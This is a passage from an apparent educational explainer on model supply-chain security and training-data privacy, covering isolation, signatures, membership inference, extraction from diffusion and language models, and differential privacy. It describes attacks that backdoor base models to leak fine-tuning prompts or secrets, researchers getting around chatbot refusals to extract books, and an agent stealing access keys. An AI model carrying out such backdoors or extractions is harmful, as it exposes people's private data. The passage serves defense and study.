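| Signature | Changes by anyone without the publisher's key | Stolen keys, malicious publishers, hidden triggers |
| Ingredient list | Long searches for systems that use a component with a known flaw | Unknown flaws and unlisted components |
| Isolated loading | Theft of data outside the isolated machine | Theft of data inside it, harmful outputs |

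Most users can use both Safetensors and the switch with almost no downside. They would have blocked two of the ARTEX agent's three methods, but they would not have protected anyone who ran the fake Privacy Filter's script or pasted Mir2k's command.

A user pins a version by specifying the hash of one exact saved state of a repository. Someone who had pinned Mir2k's models before November 26 would have kept the earlier, harmless templates. Pinning also protects against re-registered names, because the new owner's repository would not contain the pinned version and the download would fail. It also closes the 0.3-second gap in Diffusers, because both requests then get the same files. But it doesn't protect against None.py if the pinned version contains that file. If the code comes from a second repository, the user has to pin that one separately. Pinned models also don't get fixes until someone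 reviews and chooses a new version.

A hash is only as reliable as the place where the user finds it, because an attacker who controls a model's page can replace both the file and the hash next to it. A signature is harder to fake because the publisher makes it with a private key that can be kept away from the hub. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check would fail if an intruder replaced a signed model on Hugging Face.

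A valid signature shows who published a model but doesn't show how the model behaves. Whoever published the fake Privacy Filter could have signed its files with their own key, and the signature check would have succeeded. A signature would have exposed the fraud only to users who required OpenAI's key.

An AI bill of materials lists the base model, adapters, datasets and software in a product, with their versions. It saves time after someone discovers a flaw, but it doesn't prevent an attack. A company with 300 servers could use these lists to find every copy of Diffusers older than 0.38.0 without inspecting each machine. The lists are much less reliable for models than for software, because many uploaders don't state which model they started from.

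### Loading a model in isolation

Isolation is the only one of these defenses that doesn't depend on recognizing a bad file or publisher. The user runs the model on a separate machine, or in a restricted part of one, without passwords, private files or general internet access. The same precaution applies to a coding agent that reads untrusted text.

The ARTEX agent's code collected access keys from the server's environment variables, so an isolated machine should hold only the keys it needs there. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such machines download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which would have stopped the stolen data from leaving. For HDF5 files, Heber recommends giving the software access to as few files as possible and rejecting references to outside data.

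Isolation can also fail. In the July breach, the agent started on one machine that processed datasets, then gained wider control of the underlying server and collected keys to other systems. A separate physical machine is safer than a restricted program on a shared one, but it costs more.

A user who needs an old pickle model can load it once on an isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors, and move only that file to the main server. The new file can't contain any attacker's code from the old one, but its weights can still contain a backdoor.

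The card firm can't isolate its generator from customers' photos, because the generator has to read them to restyle them. Malicious code on that server could read them too. The firm can limit the loss by deleting each photo once the card is finished, keeping payment details and the illustrator's original drawings elsewhere, and blocking connections that the server starts. An attacker would then find only the adapter, the public model and the photos from orders in progress.

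## Private data recovered from a shared generator

Suppose the card firm trains its adapter on customers' photos as well as the illustrator's drawings, then deletes the photos from its server. Training on the photos changed the adapter's weights, so someone who gets the adapter may still be able to recover some of the photos or find out whose photos the firm used.

### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

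A model has memorized a training item if it can reproduce the item exactly or almost exactly. In extraction, an outsider obtains the item from the model. In membership inference, the outsider already has the item and learns only whether the developer trained the model on it.

For example, a hospital might train a generator on scans of patients with a rare tumor. If the generator can reproduce one woman's scan, it has memorized the scan, and a stranger who gets it to do so has extracted the scan. An insurer that already has a copy might learn only that the hospital used it for training, but that would reveal her diagnosis because all the patients in the training data had the tumor.

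All three concern training data. Instructions hidden in text can also make a model leak a document in its input, even if that document was not in its training data.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) points out that successful extraction is evidence of memorization. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a text was not memorized, because another method might have worked. Producing a training text does not always count as extraction, since a chatbot can repeat any paragraph that a user pastes into it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore compares training texts with similar texts that the model has never seen, and counts extraction only if the model is more likely to produce the training texts.

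### Why generators leak

Unlike a classifier, which outputs a label, a generator outputs the same kind of data it was trained on. Language models are trained to raise the probability of each next token in the training texts, and VAEs are trained to reconstruct their training images, so an exact copy of a training item scores very well in both cases. Developers want the model to learn general patterns, but copying can be easier when the training set is small or contains the same item many times.

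Anyone with the weights can also query the model privately and without limit. Sun and colleagues note that most generators do not output the confidence scores that older membership attacks on classifiers relied on, which makes attacks harder.

### Searching for a record

*GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem with generator inversion. The attacker uses the latent search described earlier to find the z whose output is closest to a record. If the remaining distance is unusually small, the record was probably in the training data.

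Suppose a generator turns one latent number into a picture of two pixels, G(z) = (z, 2z), and an attacker wants to know whether the record (1, 1.9) was in its training data. The generator's closest output is (0.96, 1.92), at z = 0.96, about 0.04 away from the record. For two records that the attacker knows were not in the training data, (1, 1) and (1, 1.2), the smallest distances are 0.45 and 0.36. If the attacker counts any record with a distance below 0.1 as training data, they conclude that (1, 1.9) was part of it.

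This test would also accuse the black picture (0, 0), which the generator reproduces exactly at z = 0 whether or not it was in the training data. Chen and colleagues correct for such easy pictures with a reference generator trained on different data:

calibrated distance = distance from the tested generator − distance from the reference generator

If the reference generator is (z, z), its distance from (1, 1.9) is 0.64, so the calibrated distance is about −0.6. The black picture scores 0, so it no longer looks suspicious.

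Chen and colleagues tested whether an attacker could identify the records used to train several GANs. The training data were celebrity faces, hospital records and the places where Instagram users had checked in. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. When the GANs were trained on up to 512 faces, the attack had an AUC above 0.95 against two of them, even when the attacker could only collect random outputs. A hospital that trains a generator on 40 tumor scans would probably be exposed to the same attack.

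The attack was less effective against GANs trained on more data and more effective when the attacker had the weights. With the weights, it still worked on GANs trained on 20,000 faces, but on GANs trained on hospital records it worked only up to about 8,000 records. Publishing a GAN's discriminator along with its generator was especially risky, because the discriminator learns directly from the real data.

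*LOGAN* (2017), the first study of membership inference on generators, included GANs trained on medical images of eyes. *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) found VAEs more vulnerable than GANs, as one would expect, since VAEs are trained to reconstruct their training data.

### Membership tests on large language models

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and found that most membership tests did little better than chance. One reason is that developers train these models on huge collections and use each text only a few times, so a single text has little influence. Seen and unseen texts also overlap, because a new article may quote sentences from the training data.

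Duan and colleagues attribute some earlier successes to flawed tests. If all the training texts are from 2020 and all the unseen ones are from 2024, an attack can tell the two apart just by recognizing newer topics.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether the attacks were simply too weak. They trained over 4,000 reference models, some with a given text and some without it, and compared how well the models predicted the text. Few attackers could afford this attack, and its AUC still stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. For the largest model, which had about a billion weights, the AUC was only 0.55.

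The objection is therefore sound for a single text in a large model's original training data, but weaker for many texts together. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership tests work on language models when the tester combines results from many documents. Suppose a test flags 52% of training texts and 48% of unseen ones. The test is almost useless for judging one article. But out of a newspaper's 10,000 articles, it would flag about 5,200 if the developer had trained on them and 4,800 if not. If the results are independent, chance would usually shift these totals by only about 50.

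The objection is also weaker for fine-tuning, where developers often train on the same few thousand examples several times. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model for two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction. An attacker may therefore be able to extract the data even when membership inference works poorly.

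### Images extracted from diffusion models

Carlini and colleagues described the best-known extraction attack on image generators in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of images that occurred many times in its training data. They also recovered 1,280 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, about 2.6%, from diffusion models trained on that dataset. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the CIFAR-10 attack needed a searchable copy of the training data and several models trained on different parts of it. An outside attacker looking for private images would not normally have access to either.

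Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, developed a much faster attack and also extracted images from Midjourney v4, a closed service. Some outputs copied most of a training picture but changed one part, which might happen if a shop uses the same sofa photograph for 50 products and changes only the fabric.

Fine-tuned models are a particular concern because people often train them on a few personal pictures and then share them. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method for extracting such pictures from models published online. The card firm's adapter would be the kind of model this method targets.

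### Text extracted from language models

In 2023, researchers used simple, repetitive prompts to get ChatGPT to print training data word for word. Later studies have measured how much of a particular work a model can reproduce.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities, so even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the chance of getting all 50 right is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%.

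Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from a large collection of books. But passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the first Harry Potter book, and those with a probability of at least 1% covered 91%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figures were 0.1% and 0.4%. A model with a low average rate of memorization can therefore still have memorized almost all of a particular work. As a check, Llama models were also tested on four books published after their training, and the only memorized text found was copyright notices and popular quotations.

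Hosted models can leak books too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue, and kept asking for more. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter book they recovered almost word for word in their best run on each model.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around a refusal? |
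|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a fair ranking. Most of the experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. The researchers told the companies about the problem, and 90 days later the method still worked on some of the systems.

The book results show that large models can store long texts, but they give little indication of how often strangers could recover private ones. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that language models memorize more as they get larger and as a text occurs more often in the training data. Many websites quote Harry Potter, while a private letter might occur only once. An outsider who extracts something that looks like a letter also has no original to compare it with, so they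 may not know whether the model made it up.

### Base models that capture fine-tuning data

Whoever publishes a base model can also prepare it to capture the data that someone else later uses to fine-tune it. Feng and Tramèr (2024) did this in *Privacy Backdoors* with "data traps", units in the network that store a training example in their weights.

A simple unit computes max(0, w·x + b), where x is the example, w is a list of weights and b is a number called the bias. If the example activates the unit, a training step adds some number c to b and c times x to w. Dividing the change in w by the change in b therefore gives x. For example, if b changes by −2 and the two weights in w change by −0.6 and −1.4, the example is (0.3, 0.7). The attacker knows the original weights and bias, and can subtract them from the fine-tuned ones to get these changes.

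Later examples would normally overwrite this information. To prevent this, Feng and Tramèr designed the unit so that the training step that stores an example usually also switches the unit off for the rest of training. They recovered dozens of examples from image and text classifiers, including recognizable gray versions of photographs and nearly perfect sentences.

These experiments used classifiers, not generators. The victim also had to fine-tune all the weights, so the results may not apply to adapters. Traps that failed to switch off could ruin the model, and the researchers reported only runs in which this did not happen. In most experiments, the attacker also needed the fine-tuned weights. With query access alone, Feng and Tramèr recovered an image from a simple network in under 10,000 queries.

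*From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) extends the idea to language models in federated training, where several organizations train a shared model without exchanging their data. It estimates that one layer prepared with traps could capture thousands of examples. Every layer except that one can use adapters.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a backdoor that lets an attacker recover private data without access to the fine-tuned weights. The attacker trains a base model to repeat prompts from its training data when given a secret instruction. After a company fine-tunes the model on its own data, the same instruction makes the model repeat the company's prompts. For an insurer, these might be customers' questions about their illnesses.

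The experiments used four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the prompts word for word. This rose to 94.9% in an ideal case where the attacker knew how the prompts began and could take a very large number of samples. Longer fine-tuning made the attack more effective because the model memorized the new prompts better.

The attack depends on training the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers, which makes it memorize both. Several popular fine-tuning programs do this, but developers can change the setting. Training on the answers alone should remove most of the risk to the prompts, although private details in the answers could still leak. The attack also takes many queries, which a company might notice if it monitors usage. Even the smallest version of the main test allowed up to 100,000 responses.

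Attackers can also use the code that comes with a model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that such code can make a model memorize passwords and similar secrets during fine-tuning. The attack recovered over 98% of these secrets in the paper's standard setup.

In another paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Wen and colleagues describe a base model that makes membership inference on fine-tuning data more accurate. They recommend checking hashes as a short-term defense against tampered copies.

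### Deduplication and output filters

Deduplication removes repeated items before training. It takes few resources and does not make the model worse at anything useful. According to *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research on diffusion models, images that occur more often in the training data are easier to extract, and removing duplicates reduces memorization. But Webster still extracted near-copies from systems whose developers had removed duplicates. A program that looks for identical pictures would keep all 50 versions of the sofa. Deduplication also does little for a small fine-tuning set, because the developer usually trains the model on every example several times anyway.

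An output filter blocks responses that closely match the training data. The filter can stop a hosted model from accidentally copying that data, but it does not protect downloaded weights. An attacker may also get past the filter by asking for the text in a slightly different form. If the filter blocks only training data, an attacker can use a refusal to confirm that a text was in the training set.

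### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means better protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions, such as 0.00001. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman's record was in the data. If δ is zero and ε is 1, nothing the attacker learns from the model can raise this above about 73%. If ε is 8, it could rise to 99.97%.

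The usual method of differentially private training, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each training example, shortens any gradient that is too long, and adds random noise. No single example can then change the weights much. Unlike a filter, this protection stays in place when the developer publishes the weights.

However, DP-SGD can make the model much worse. Zhang and colleagues applied it while fine-tuning a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems. The last column shows how closely, on average, the extracted text matched real training prompts.

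| Privacy setting | Correct answers on new problems | Average match |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 14.0% | 50.9% |
| ε = 100 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| ε = 16 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| ε = 4 | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Extraction almost stopped, but the model lost at least two thirds of its accuracy. Training also took about 1.5 times as much time and memory.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller loss of quality when they trained a face-generating GAN with differential privacy. Its FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, rose from 14.86 to 15.63. Training took ten times as long. To keep the pictures good, they had to add so little noise that ε was over 10 billion, which guarantees practically no privacy. Membership inference became less accurate but still did better than guessing. For the other GANs, differential privacy made the output unacceptably bad.

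Feng and Tramèr conclude that a large ε is unsafe when the base model comes from someone the developer doesn't trust. They prepared a base model for membership inference, and the amount it leaked came close to the theoretical limit. Developers often accept a large ε because attacks usually reveal less than the formula allows, and the results in the table seem to support this, since even ε = 100 stopped nearly all the extraction. The two results are compatible because finding out whether a known record was in the data is easier than recovering an unknown one word for word.

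Differential privacy protects individual records, so a person who contributed several records gets weaker protection. If a customer has ten photos in the training set and the developer treats each as a separate record, a guarantee of ε = 1 per photo becomes a much weaker ε = 10 for all ten together. The developer can instead treat all of one person's photos as a single record, but this usually requires more noise.

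An easier option is for the card firm to leave customers' photos out of the training data, because the adapter can learn the illustrator's style from the drawings alone. The firm should still keep the adapter private, since a competitor might be able to extract the drawings from it.
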